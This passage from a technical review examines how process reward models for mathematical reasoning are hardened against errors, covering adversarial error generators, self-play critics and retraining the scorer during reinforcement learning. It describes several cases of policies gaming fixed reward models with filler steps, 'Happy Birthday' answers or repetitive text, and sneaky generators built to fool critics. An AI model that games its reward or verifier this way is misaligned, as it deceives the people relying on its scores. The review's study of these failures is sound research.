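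In the fraction problem, the reference step might expand 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. If the generator changes the 14 to a 7, as in Solution B, the text is nearly the same but the equation is no longer equivalent. The oracle handles this kind of error best and can confidently label the step wrong.

The comparison tests agreement with the reference, so it could mark a correct step as wrong. For example, 5x = 6x − 14 and 6x = 5x + 14 are equivalent, but if the symbolic check moves all the terms in each equation to the left, it compares 14 − x with x − 14 and finds a difference. A PRM trained on labels like that would learn to reject harmless rearrangements. Juneja and colleagues do not report how often the oracle agrees with human readers. However, their finished PRM agreed with the human labels on part of PRM800K's test set more often than the baselines did, which suggests that most of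 the oracle's labels were sound.

Unlike some of the projects discussed earlier, APRM uses an oracle to label training steps but not to score its main tests, which measure whether a solver's final answers are right. Systematic errors in the oracle's labels can therefore make the PRM worse, but they cannot mask the damage in the test results.

### How the errors change during training

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die whose faces show 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After one roll, if the top number is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll.

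| Training step | What the generator wrote | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The die has three odd and three even numbers | It has two odd numbers and four even ones |
| 1,000 | After an odd roll, all the numbers double | Only the odd numbers do |
| 3,000 | The chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, which averages to 1/4 | An even first roll is twice as likely, so the average needs weights |

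The right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9. A reader can spot the first mistake by counting. The second seems right until the reader rereads the problem. In the third, every calculation is correct but the way of combining them is wrong.

The example supports the claim that errors get subtler, though it is a single problem that the researchers picked. It also raises the question of how strictly the oracle enforced its limit on edit distance. The later two texts share so little wording with the correct step shown beside them that they should fail that limit, unless the generator was rewriting some other step. The strictness matters because a generator confined to small edits could hardly have produced the third mistake.

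A plot of how often the generator fooled the PRM over the 5,000 steps would be more informative than examples. A falling rate would mean that the PRM was improving faster than the generator, while a steady rate would mean that the generator kept finding new weaknesses.

### Solver accuracy

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide four other models, called solvers, on five mathematics benchmarks. The strongest trained baseline was a PRM built with the ReST-MCTS method, one of the tree-search loops. They also compared APRM with Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method in which the solver explores several branches of reasoning and evaluates them itself.

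The APRM preprint reports an average lead of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, but that figure does not match its benchmark scores. The table below gives each solver's simple mean over the five benchmarks.

| Solver | Tree of Thoughts | ReST-MCTS | APRM | APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS | Lead according to the printed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
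| Gemma-3-27B | 77.8% | 79.9% | 81.8% | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 71.5% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The main problem is in the third row. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, ReST-MCTS beats Tree of Thoughts on four benchmarks and trails by 0.9 points on the fifth, yet its printed average is 7.6 points lower. The scores of the prompting methods suggest test sets of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 problems, and most of the printed averages fit a mean weighted by those sizes. With those weights, the average for ReST-MCTS is 82.6, but the table has 72.6. One digit is probably wrong, although the printed average for rStar-Math with the same solver is also about 9 points too low.

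Juneja and colleagues cite the 7.6-point deficit as evidence that PRMs trained on data that does not adapt become less useful as the solver gets larger. With the average corrected to 82.6, ReST-MCTS beats Tree of Thoughts by 2.4 points on the larger Gemma model and by 1.6 on the smaller one, so these results don't show that decline.

The biggest gains came on problem types the PRM had not trained on, according to the ICML 2026 summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, and the individual scores support this. Averaged over the four solvers, APRM trailed ReST-MCTS by 0.9 points on MATH, the source of its training data, and led on the other four benchmarks. The preprint's text reports the largest lead as 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from Indian entrance exams. However, the preprint's scores show a lead of 3.1 points there and 5.2 on OlympiadBench, so the text may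 name the wrong benchmark.

A lead of 2.3 points is modest but probably real. If the two PRMs give different results on a tenth of the 849 or so problems, the standard error for one solver is about 1.1 points. APRM also leads with all four solvers. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, it beats ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with every solver. With the smallest solver, however, both score well below Tree of Thoughts, which reaches 47.6 per cent against 43.2 for APRM.

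A more useful question for a hardening study is whether the generator's adaptation helps. The closest thing to a control is a baseline labelled "Hard Neg.", presumably trained on hard errors that did not change in response to the PRM. Its simple mean was 3.3 points below APRM's with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 points below with Gemma-3-27B. A cleaner comparison would train one PRM against the evolving generator and another against a frozen copy of it, with the same number of errors.

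All of these tests capped the solver at five samples per step, so the results give one point on an overoptimisation curve for the finished PRM and none for its earlier versions.

Juneja and colleagues also put the PRM under more pressure by using it to train Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on MATH problems. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with the sum of the PRM's step scores. The trained model reached 86.8 per cent on MATH with APRM and 83.0 with the ReST-MCTS scorer, compared with 80.0 when only the final answer counted. Rewarding correct answers limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the PRM's errors. Juneja and colleagues report only the final accuracy, so it is unknown whether accuracy had peaked earlier in training.

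### Unstable training and the equilibrium theorem

Adversarial training can cycle, with each model undoing the other's last improvement. To guard against this, Juneja and colleagues penalised each model for moving away from its starting point and added a bonus for varied output. They also used optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), an update rule that damps such cycles by using the previous gradient as well as the current one. The table shows the results of removing the variety bonus, OGDA or both, with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

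| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| No variety bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| No OGDA | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% |
| Neither | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% |

On average across these benchmarks, removing the bonus lowers APRM's score by 4.2 points and removing OGDA lowers it by 5.9, while full APRM leads ReST-MCTS by only about 3.3. A PRM trained against a generator without these precautions would therefore have done worse than one trained on ordinary tree-search data. If a developer tries adversarial retraining once and sees no gain, the result may reflect the optimiser more than the adversarial data.

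The generator also seems to matter more than the PRM's size. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-2-13B for both models raised average accuracy by about 3.8 points, and more of the gain came from changing the generator. But Llama-2 is an older family trained on less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The paper includes two theorems about the game. The first is that a Nash equilibrium exists, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. This follows from a standard result, because a maximum step length and a finite vocabulary allow only finitely many possible steps. But the theorem allows any probability distribution over steps as a strategy, so the two networks may be unable to represent the equilibrium, and Juneja and colleagues explicitly do not claim to find it.

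The second theorem, on convergence, needs a stronger condition called strong monotonicity, under which the players' adjustments together pull them back towards the equilibrium. The paper derives this condition from the penalties, which make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy. But strong concavity doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity in a game where one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and receive xy − 0.005x² and xy − 0.005y². Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own number, and the only equilibrium is at zero. Yet once both numbers are slightly positive, each player gains by raising its own, which moves them both away from the equilibrium. Stronger penalties would prevent this, but APRM sets both of its coefficients to only 0.01.

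Even an exact equilibrium would not determine the overoptimisation curve. It would apply to a PRM scoring one rewritten step at a time from one particular generator, whereas best-of-1,000 uses the PRM to rank complete solutions written by a different model. The theorem does not limit how highly the PRM scores the most misleading of those solutions.

### Edited errors and the errors that search finds

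The finished PRM still missed mistakes in which a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one example, it accepted a step where GPT-OSS-120B applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate with every term, but here they come in blocks, with three negative terms, then five positive, then seven negative.

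The example also shows how hard such errors are for people to judge. The paper's comment describes the series as conditionally convergent, but it diverges. The sum of each block of terms has an absolute value of about 2, so the partial sums keep oscillating.

In the other example, a solver had to decide whether a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) is at most 3/2 for positive a, b and c that add up to 3. It used Jensen's inequality, which needs x/(1 + x²) to be concave, but the function is concave only up to √3 and the variables can be larger. The conclusion is still true because each term is at most 1/2, so this solution, like Solution E, reaches a right answer by invalid reasoning.

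Juneja and colleagues suspect that a generator of this size struggles to write errors about theorem conditions. The training problems could be another reason, since the generator has few chances to violate those conditions if few of the reference steps invoke a theorem that has them. The oracle checks for this kind of mistake, but the check is useful only if the generator produces such steps.

Theorem conditions are one example of a more general gap between errors made by editing and errors found by search. Solution D correctly checks that 14/35 equals 2/5 before giving its wrong answer, the denominator 35. An edit to the last reference step could produce the same wrong answer by changing "the numerator is 14" to "the numerator is 35", but it would lack everything that made Solution D convincing. A PRM could learn to reject the edited version without learning anything about Solution D.

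The generator also always starts from a correct partial solution, so APRM's training data contains no steps that continue from an earlier mistake. A search often continues for many steps after a mistake that the PRM has missed, and the later steps can follow correctly from the wrong one. APRM also treats every true step as good, so it would not discourage true but useless steps like those in the beam search of Fadeeva and colleagues.

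The generator and a wide search also choose errors differently. The generator learns to write whatever often fools the PRM, even if no solver would write it. A wide search picks the solution that the PRM overrates most from those the policy writes. If the two sets of errors overlap little, the PRM can become very hard for the generator to fool while best-of-1,000 keeps returning the same wrong solutions. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that a model trained to maximise the scores of existing PRMs earned nearly perfect scores while getting under 4 per cent of the mathematics right.

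One advantage of editing over sampling is that once a generator has learned a rare mistake, it can produce it for every problem. APRM's gains on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that at least some of the edited errors resemble mistakes that solvers make. To measure the overlap, a researcher could collect wrong solutions that the PRM ranks first among 1,000 before adversarial training and count how many it rejects afterward.

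### The self-play critic

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also trains an error writer against a critic that judges single steps. Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The error writer, called the "sneaky generator", first learns from pairs of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one using one of five common types of error. The critic learns from about 21,800 short critiques that agree with PRM800K's labels. SPC needs no new human labels, but its initial training relies on the existing ones in PRM800K.

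A round of the game then runs as follows:

1. Several language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, solve a set of problems.
2. The error writer rewrites one randomly chosen step of a correct solution.
3. The model that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one.
4. The rewritten step counts as a valid error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time and the rewritten one never does.
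5. The critic judges the valid errors, mixed with correct steps.
6. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for right verdicts, and the error writer for valid errors that the critic misses.

The test in steps 3 and 4 serves the same purpose as APRM's oracle. It does not require the error to look like the reference, so it can accept stranger mistakes. It accepts a wrong step only if the solver fails to recover from it. This excludes many obvious slips, which the solver may notice and correct, and faulty lines like the one in Solution E, from which the solver can still reach the right answer. The critic therefore trains on errors that change the outcome, which suits a curve measured with an answer key better than one measured by people who read the steps.

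Including rewrites that failed to mislead the solver in the training data helped the error writer. After one round, 25.4 per cent of its attempts misled the solver under the full method, compared with only 12.1 per cent when those failed rewrites were left out.

### Two rounds of results

SPC reports the critic's performance on human-labelled steps after each round. The test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These scores cannot be compared with the usual F1 scores on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first error in a whole solution. DeltaBench, the third benchmark, includes steps from reasoning models that write very long solutions.

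| Measure | Before the game | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, right steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, right steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

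All three averages rose in both rounds, but the critic did not always catch more errors. On PRM800K, the first round raised the share of wrong steps it caught by 12 percentage points and the share of right steps it rejected by 8, and the second round reversed most of that. On DeltaBench, the critic missed 47 per cent of the wrong steps after two rounds, up from 36 per cent before self-play. The average improved there only because the critic accepted many more of the right steps. The higher miss rate may make it easier for a search to find wrong solutions that the critic accepts.

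The second round's 77.7 per cent in the table came from training the original critic again, rather than from further training of the first-round critic. Chen and colleagues first had the retrained error writer play against the retrained critic, but accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. They suggest that the game had become too one-sided, because the error writer fooled the critic with only 13.2 per cent of its valid errors. They then had the retrained error writer play against the original critic, where it won 32.5 per cent of the time, and trained the original critic on the data from both rounds.

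SPC also tested each version of the error writer against more than one critic, which gives a small cross-round grid. The grid measures deception instead of accuracy at each search budget. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| Error writer | Attempts that make the solver fail | Share of these that fool the original critic | Share that fool the round 1 critic | Attempts that do both, round 1 critic |
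|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| Round 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 5.0% |

Every error writer fooled the round 1 critic less often than the original critic, so retraining helped even against error writers the critic had not yet trained against. But the share of attempts that fooled the round 1 critic nearly doubled as the error writer improved. Testing the retrained critic only on the errors it trained on would have missed this increase.

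For problem solving, SPC uses the critic in a simple search. The solver writes a step, and if the critic rejects it, the solver tries again, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on MATH from 78.0 to 83.0 per cent. A majority vote over five such searches reached 85.2 per cent, compared with 82.0 for a majority vote without the search. SPC reports these results only for the finished critic, so they do not show what each round added.

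Such a search would probably not reveal a peak even with a larger limit on retries. Suppose the solver's next step is sound 60 per cent of the time, and the critic accepts 90 per cent of sound steps and 20 per cent of unsound ones. The search then keeps a sound step 77 per cent of the time with one retry, 86.9 per cent with five, and 87.1 per cent with unlimited retries. Extra retries do not give the search more chances to find the critic's worst mistake, because it takes the first step that passes, whereas best-of-N and beam search select for the highest scores.

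### Better error detection and the peak

A critic that catches more errors should raise accuracy at small budgets, where most of the wrong solutions competing with the right ones contain ordinary mistakes. Whether the peak moves depends on the few wrong solutions that the scorer would rank above everything else. In a hypothetical example, half of the policy's solutions are wrong, and one wrong solution in 100 contains a rare error that gets a top score whenever the scorer misses it.

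| Scorer | Ordinary errors caught | Rare errors caught | All errors caught | Pool size with an even chance of a missed rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 0% | 69.3% | 139 |
| Retrained on ordinary errors | 80% | 0% | 79.2% | 139 |
| Retrained on rare errors | 70% | 80% | 70.1% | 693 |

The first kind of retraining raises the detection rate by 10 points but leaves the risk at large search budgets unchanged. The second raises it by less than 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance on most benchmarks, but allows a search five times as large at the same risk.

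SPC's gains of 5 to 7 points could be of either kind, and ProcessBench results don't show which, because the benchmark's steps come from ordinary samples. To find out, a researcher would need to have each round's critic score the same large pools of solutions, using its probability of a "correct" verdict as the score. The researcher could use the same pools to test APRM, but would first have to train it again and save copies of the PRM at intervals.

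## Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning: PRIME and DeepSeekMath-V2

Training a policy on a scorer's output can uncover the scorer's mistakes without a separate error writer. PRIME and DeepSeekMath-V2, both from 2025, retrain the scorer as the policy changes. Experiments with fixed PRMs show the failures that this retraining has to prevent.

### How policies exploit a fixed PRM

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, its accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9 to 30.6 per cent. When they added the PRM's score for every step to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data and later fell further.

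The policy had learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored 0.98. It then wrote steps containing only an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). These scores are low but positive, so every extra step added to the total, which reached 146.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes to the reward. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is always the first step's score.

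*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third rule, called PURE. It gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and gives later steps nothing. This matches the minimum rule many developers use to rank finished solutions.

The table applies the rules to Solution A, the correct solution to the fraction problem, with and without 20 filler steps that the PRM scores 0.15 each. The Clip threshold is 0.9.

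| Rule | Solution A | Solution A with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Clip | 0 | −15 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum (PURE) | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Clip and Delta together stopped the damage, but the PRM added little for the small model. The model reached 31.4 per cent on MATH, less than a point above training on final answers alone.

### What PURE fixed and what it did not

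Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent by step 80. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint reached 49.3 per cent.

At step 270, however, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Changing the rule for combining scores had delayed the failure without retraining the PRM, much as a majority vote improved beam search with a fixed scorer.

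The exploit also changed, from writing plans without ever solving the problem under summation to writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing under the minimum rule. Extra steps cannot raise a minimum, and a very short answer has few steps that could lower it. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you" cannot account for the missing solution.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes summation as a structural bias that PURE solves. The failure at step 270 suggests summation is only part of the cause. Liu and colleagues' survey points to noisier rewards, possibly from too few step labels, and notes that rewards for whole solutions can outperform PRMs in reinforcement learning.

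Cheng and colleagues got their best average, 53.3 per cent, by combining the PRM with rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the training problems. The added rewards made training more stable, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because most of the 4-point lead over the PRM alone comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points.

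Checking final answers did not prevent every collapse either. In a run with the PRM's rewards doubled, the policy began at step 361 to write long, highly repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and accuracy collapsed by step 365. Giving no reward to solutions detected as repetitive helped little, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed. If a policy can fail this quickly, retraining the scorer every few hundred steps may be too slow.

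### PRIME: a PRM that learns from final answers

Cheng and colleagues kept their PRM fixed and recommended retraining it alongside the policy in future work. PRIME, released two months earlier, already updated its PRM at every training step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needed a PRM that they could update without step labels, since labelling steps by hand is slow and estimating the labels from rollouts requires about ten times as much sampling.

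They used an implicit PRM, an approach from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It is a language model that learns only whether whole solutions are right, but that can also score each token, a word or part of a word. The score for token t is

r(t) = β ln[P(t)/P₀(t)],

where P(t) is the probability that the PRM assigns to the token given the text so far, P₀(t) is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is 0.05. Adding up the tokens gives a score for the whole solution, the same expression that V-STaR used to train its verifier. Training raises this total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

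The last line of Solution D gives the denominator, 35, instead of the numerator. Suppose the PRM comes to assign "35" a tenth of the probability that the reference model does. That token then scores 0.05 × ln 0.1, or about −0.12. The label marks the whole solution as wrong without locating the error, so the PRM has to learn from many solutions which tokens to penalise. Solution E is labelled right because it reaches the right answer, even though it does so through a faulty line, and training may reward that line.

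One training step of PRIME runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the problem asks for code, and PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions.
4. The PRM trains on the new solutions and their labels.
5. The policy trains on the PRM's scores and the answer check together.

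Each step is a very small hardening round. PRIME does not search for wrong solutions that score highly, but it trains the policy to score highly, so solutions that exploit a mistake in the PRM should soon become common in the PRM's training data. "Happy Birthday" would count as wrong immediately because it has no final answer. It might pass under PRM800K's labelling scheme because it contains no mathematical mistake.

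Cui and colleagues also argue that the token scores speed up learning without changing which policy is best, citing a theorem on reward shaping. But the theorem requires the shaping rewards to add up to the same total for every finished solution to a given problem. In PRIME, the token scores add up to the PRM's score for the whole solution, which varies between solutions. A policy can therefore still gain by writing wrong solutions that the PRM overrates.

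### Frozen and updated PRMs

Cui and colleagues compared three runs to test whether the updates matter. They measured each PRM's accuracy by pairing right and wrong solutions from the current policy and checking whether the PRM scored the right one higher.

| PRM at the start | Updated during training | PRM's accuracy over training | Rank by policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500,000 extra solutions | No | Starts high, then gradually falls | Third |
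| Trained on 500,000 extra solutions | Yes | Rises | Second |
| Copy of the starting policy | Yes | Rises | First |

The frozen PRM could have become less accurate because the policy learned to exploit it, or because a better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, which makes its solutions harder to judge. The second explanation is probably not enough on its own, because the updated PRMs became more accurate while judging even better policies.

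The best PRM started as a copy of the reference model, with no training as a scorer, so at first it gave every token a score of 0. It still led to a better policy than a PRM trained in advance on 500,000 solutions from other models. Cui and colleagues suggest that a PRM is less affected by unfamiliar data if it starts as a copy of the policy and learns only from that policy's solutions. As in the iterated RLHF experiment, the choice of training solutions seems to matter as well as their number.

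The comparison has no control PRM trained on an equal number of new solutions from the starting policy, so some of the benefit could come from training on more data.

In the main run, the policy's accuracy developed as follows. The average covers five mathematics benchmarks and two in programming.

| Training step | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| 80 | 68.2% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
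| 160 | 72.0% | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| 240 | 78.2% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| 320 | 77.8% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| 592 | 79.2% | 42.1% | 43.9% |
| 240, answer check only | 73.2% | 35.4% | 36.9% |

In a separate run of 800 steps, accuracy was still rising steadily at the end, so any peak would come after step 800. This is weak evidence that the PRM had become hard to exploit, because the answer check rewarded correct solutions throughout and limited what the policy could gain from the PRM's mistakes.

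Updating the PRM did not always prevent a plateau. When Cui and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning and trained a base model directly, it improved much faster but levelled off after about 50 steps. They suggest this happened because its answers had become less varied.

A more accurate PRM also did not always produce a better policy. In one variant, training the PRM on each batch before scoring it raised the PRM's accuracy but left the policy's accuracy about the same. A larger PRM did not help either. PRMs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to policies with average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 per cent.

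### DeepSeekMath-V2: a scorer for proofs

PRIME depends on checking final answers, which is impossible when the task is to write a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier scores whole proofs, so it is not strictly a PRM, but its criticism can identify a faulty step.

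Mathematical experts first scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. The reward didn't depend on whether the verifier identified the real error. A verifier could earn the full reward for correctly giving Solution B a score of 0, even if it flagged the valid cross-multiplication instead of the wrongly expanded bracket.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the verifier's criticisms are real and whether they justify its score. The training data were experts' ratings of a sample of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward was then its score accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its score accuracy stayed the same. But the meta-verifier's ratings were both part of the reward and the measure of improvement, so the verifier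 may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

The policy, or proof generator, writes a proof followed by an evaluation of it. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its evaluation,

and the verifier supplies the judgements. The table assumes that the written evaluation gets the top quality rating.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
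|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, denied | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error that the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for denying it if the verifier detects the error. If the verifier misses it, a flawed proof gets the same reward as a sound one. Training can therefore push the generator toward convincing but flawed proofs, so the verifier has to keep improving.

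### Replacing human labels with extra checks

In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then the generator, which started from the verifier's weights. They then combined both abilities in one model, which they used to initialize the next iteration's verifier. They trained the verifier on the generator's new proofs, especially those with flaws that a single reading might miss.

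Experts could label these proofs, with the verifier's analyses to help them, but the work became slower as the errors got subtler. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
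3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If none of the analyses finds a real problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. Otherwise, the procedure discards the proof.

Repeated analysis helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis detects an error 10 per cent of the time, at least one of 64 will detect it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the rate is 1 per cent, the chance falls to 47 per cent. If the verifier never detects a type of error, extra analyses do not help, and its new training data will miss the same errors.

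The procedure also discards the disputed proofs, which may include some of the most useful for hardening the scorer. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no rate of agreement.

### Accuracy against search effort

*DeepSeekMath-V2* evaluates only the final generator, so it does not show what each iteration added. It does plot proof quality against one kind of search effort, the number of revisions. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the generator could revise its proof up to seven times, and the average score improved substantially with more revisions. Choosing the best of 32 final proofs by the generator's own scores gave better results than the average.

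The final verifier graded both results by majority vote over 32 analyses. Because it came from the same training loop as the generator, true quality could fall in ways it fails to detect.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. Each round takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with 8 analyses and generates a revised proof for each pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, so it can generate up to about 8,200 revised proofs for one problem.

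Human experts graded the highest-scored proofs from this search. The system fully solved 5 of 6 problems from IMO 2025, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the generator typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

These results are good evidence that heavy search had not generally filled the top of the ranking with convincing but wrong proofs. But even if all 20 approved proofs were sound and there were no false approvals elsewhere, the true rate of false approvals could be as high as 14 per cent. The experts also did not grade the proofs that a smaller search would have selected, or those that an earlier verifier would have preferred, so the position of the peak is unknown.

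### Training steps, KL and search budget

A later peak in training would not necessarily mean a later peak in search. Training steps count updates to the policy, but the number of gradient updates per step varies between projects, with four in PRIME and one in PURE. KL makes runs easier to compare, but two policies at the same KL can have moved in different directions. Neither training steps nor KL measures the search budget, which can grow while the policy stays the same.

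The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained did well on one of these axes and badly on another. It reached 62.6 per cent on MATH when picking from 1,024 solutions by an ordinary policy, compared with 57.4 per cent for majority voting. But another policy trained with the PRM as its only reward learned to write "Happy Birthday". An ordinary policy would almost never write such an answer, but reinforcement learning can produce it gradually by repeatedly favouring slightly emptier answers.

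The two kinds of pressure can also add up. A policy trained against a scorer already writes mostly solutions that score highly, so the scores may do little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Best-of-N performance could then peak at a smaller N than with the original policy.

A researcher could find PRIME's search peak by saving the PRM at several training steps and having each version rank the same large pools of solutions sampled from the starting policy. The first version should come from around step 80, because the untrained PRM gives every solution the same score. The researcher could find the training peak by freezing each saved PRM and training a new copy of the starting policy against it, without the answer check, while recording accuracy and KL throughout. Both tests would need the missing control PRM.

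A test of DeepSeekMath-V2 could have each iteration's verifier choose from the same pools of proofs at budgets of 1, 8, 64 and 512, with experts grading the selections. With three verifiers and the 31 shortlist problems, the experts would grade at most 310 proofs. But if two budgets gave different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points. A useful test would need several times as many problems, and most of the cost would be the experts' time.

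## What the cases show together, and how diminishing returns appear

To find out whether hardening moves a peak, a researcher has to test scorers from several rounds on the same policy at many search budgets. Most published cases either compare several rounds' scorers on one policy or vary the search budget. A short arXiv search in October 2026 for PRM curves by hardening round found no study that does both, though the search was too narrow to rule one out. The closest matches are ReST-MCTS, which plots accuracy against generated tokens for more than one round, and AgentPRM, which plots best-of-N curves for every round's policy.

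### AgentPRM: best-of-N curves by round

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game itself determines whether the player has succeeded, so the gold reference is reliable. Each of the three rounds ran as follows:

1. The current policy, with 3 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at the training tasks.
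2. Each action got a target value, the average result of the attempts that included it.
3. A PRM trained on these values.
4. The policy trained against the PRM.

At test time, the policy proposes N actions on every turn and the PRM picks one. A game lasts up to 30 turns, so when N is 16 the PRM scores up to 480 actions per game.

Choudhury tested budgets from N = 1 to N = 32. For the starting policy and the first trained policy, success rose substantially with N, mostly above 16. The later policies gained less, which Choudhury attributes partly to limited room for improvement and partly to overoptimisation. Choudhury does not report a peak budget for any round. The table shows the results at N = 16 on 134 unfamiliar games.

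| Policy | PRM | Policy alone | Best of 16 | Extra games won | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | First | 64.9% | 67.9% | 4 | 9% |
| After round 1 | First | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14 | 40% |
| After round 2 | Second | 85.8% | 88.8% | 4 | 21% |
| After round 3 | Third | 88.1% | 91.0% | 4 | 25% |

The first two rows use the same PRM, but search added 14 wins with the newer policy and only 4 with the older one. A better policy can therefore change the benefit of search even when the PRM stays the same. In the last two rows, the benefit looks small partly because few failures remained.

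AgentPRM is also not strictly a case of hardening, because its PRM was trained on all the policy's attempts rather than on selected mistakes. Policies still exploited the PRM when it stayed fixed for too long, and success fell from 82 to 70 per cent while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the exploitation with several PRMs trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together.

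### The cases side by side

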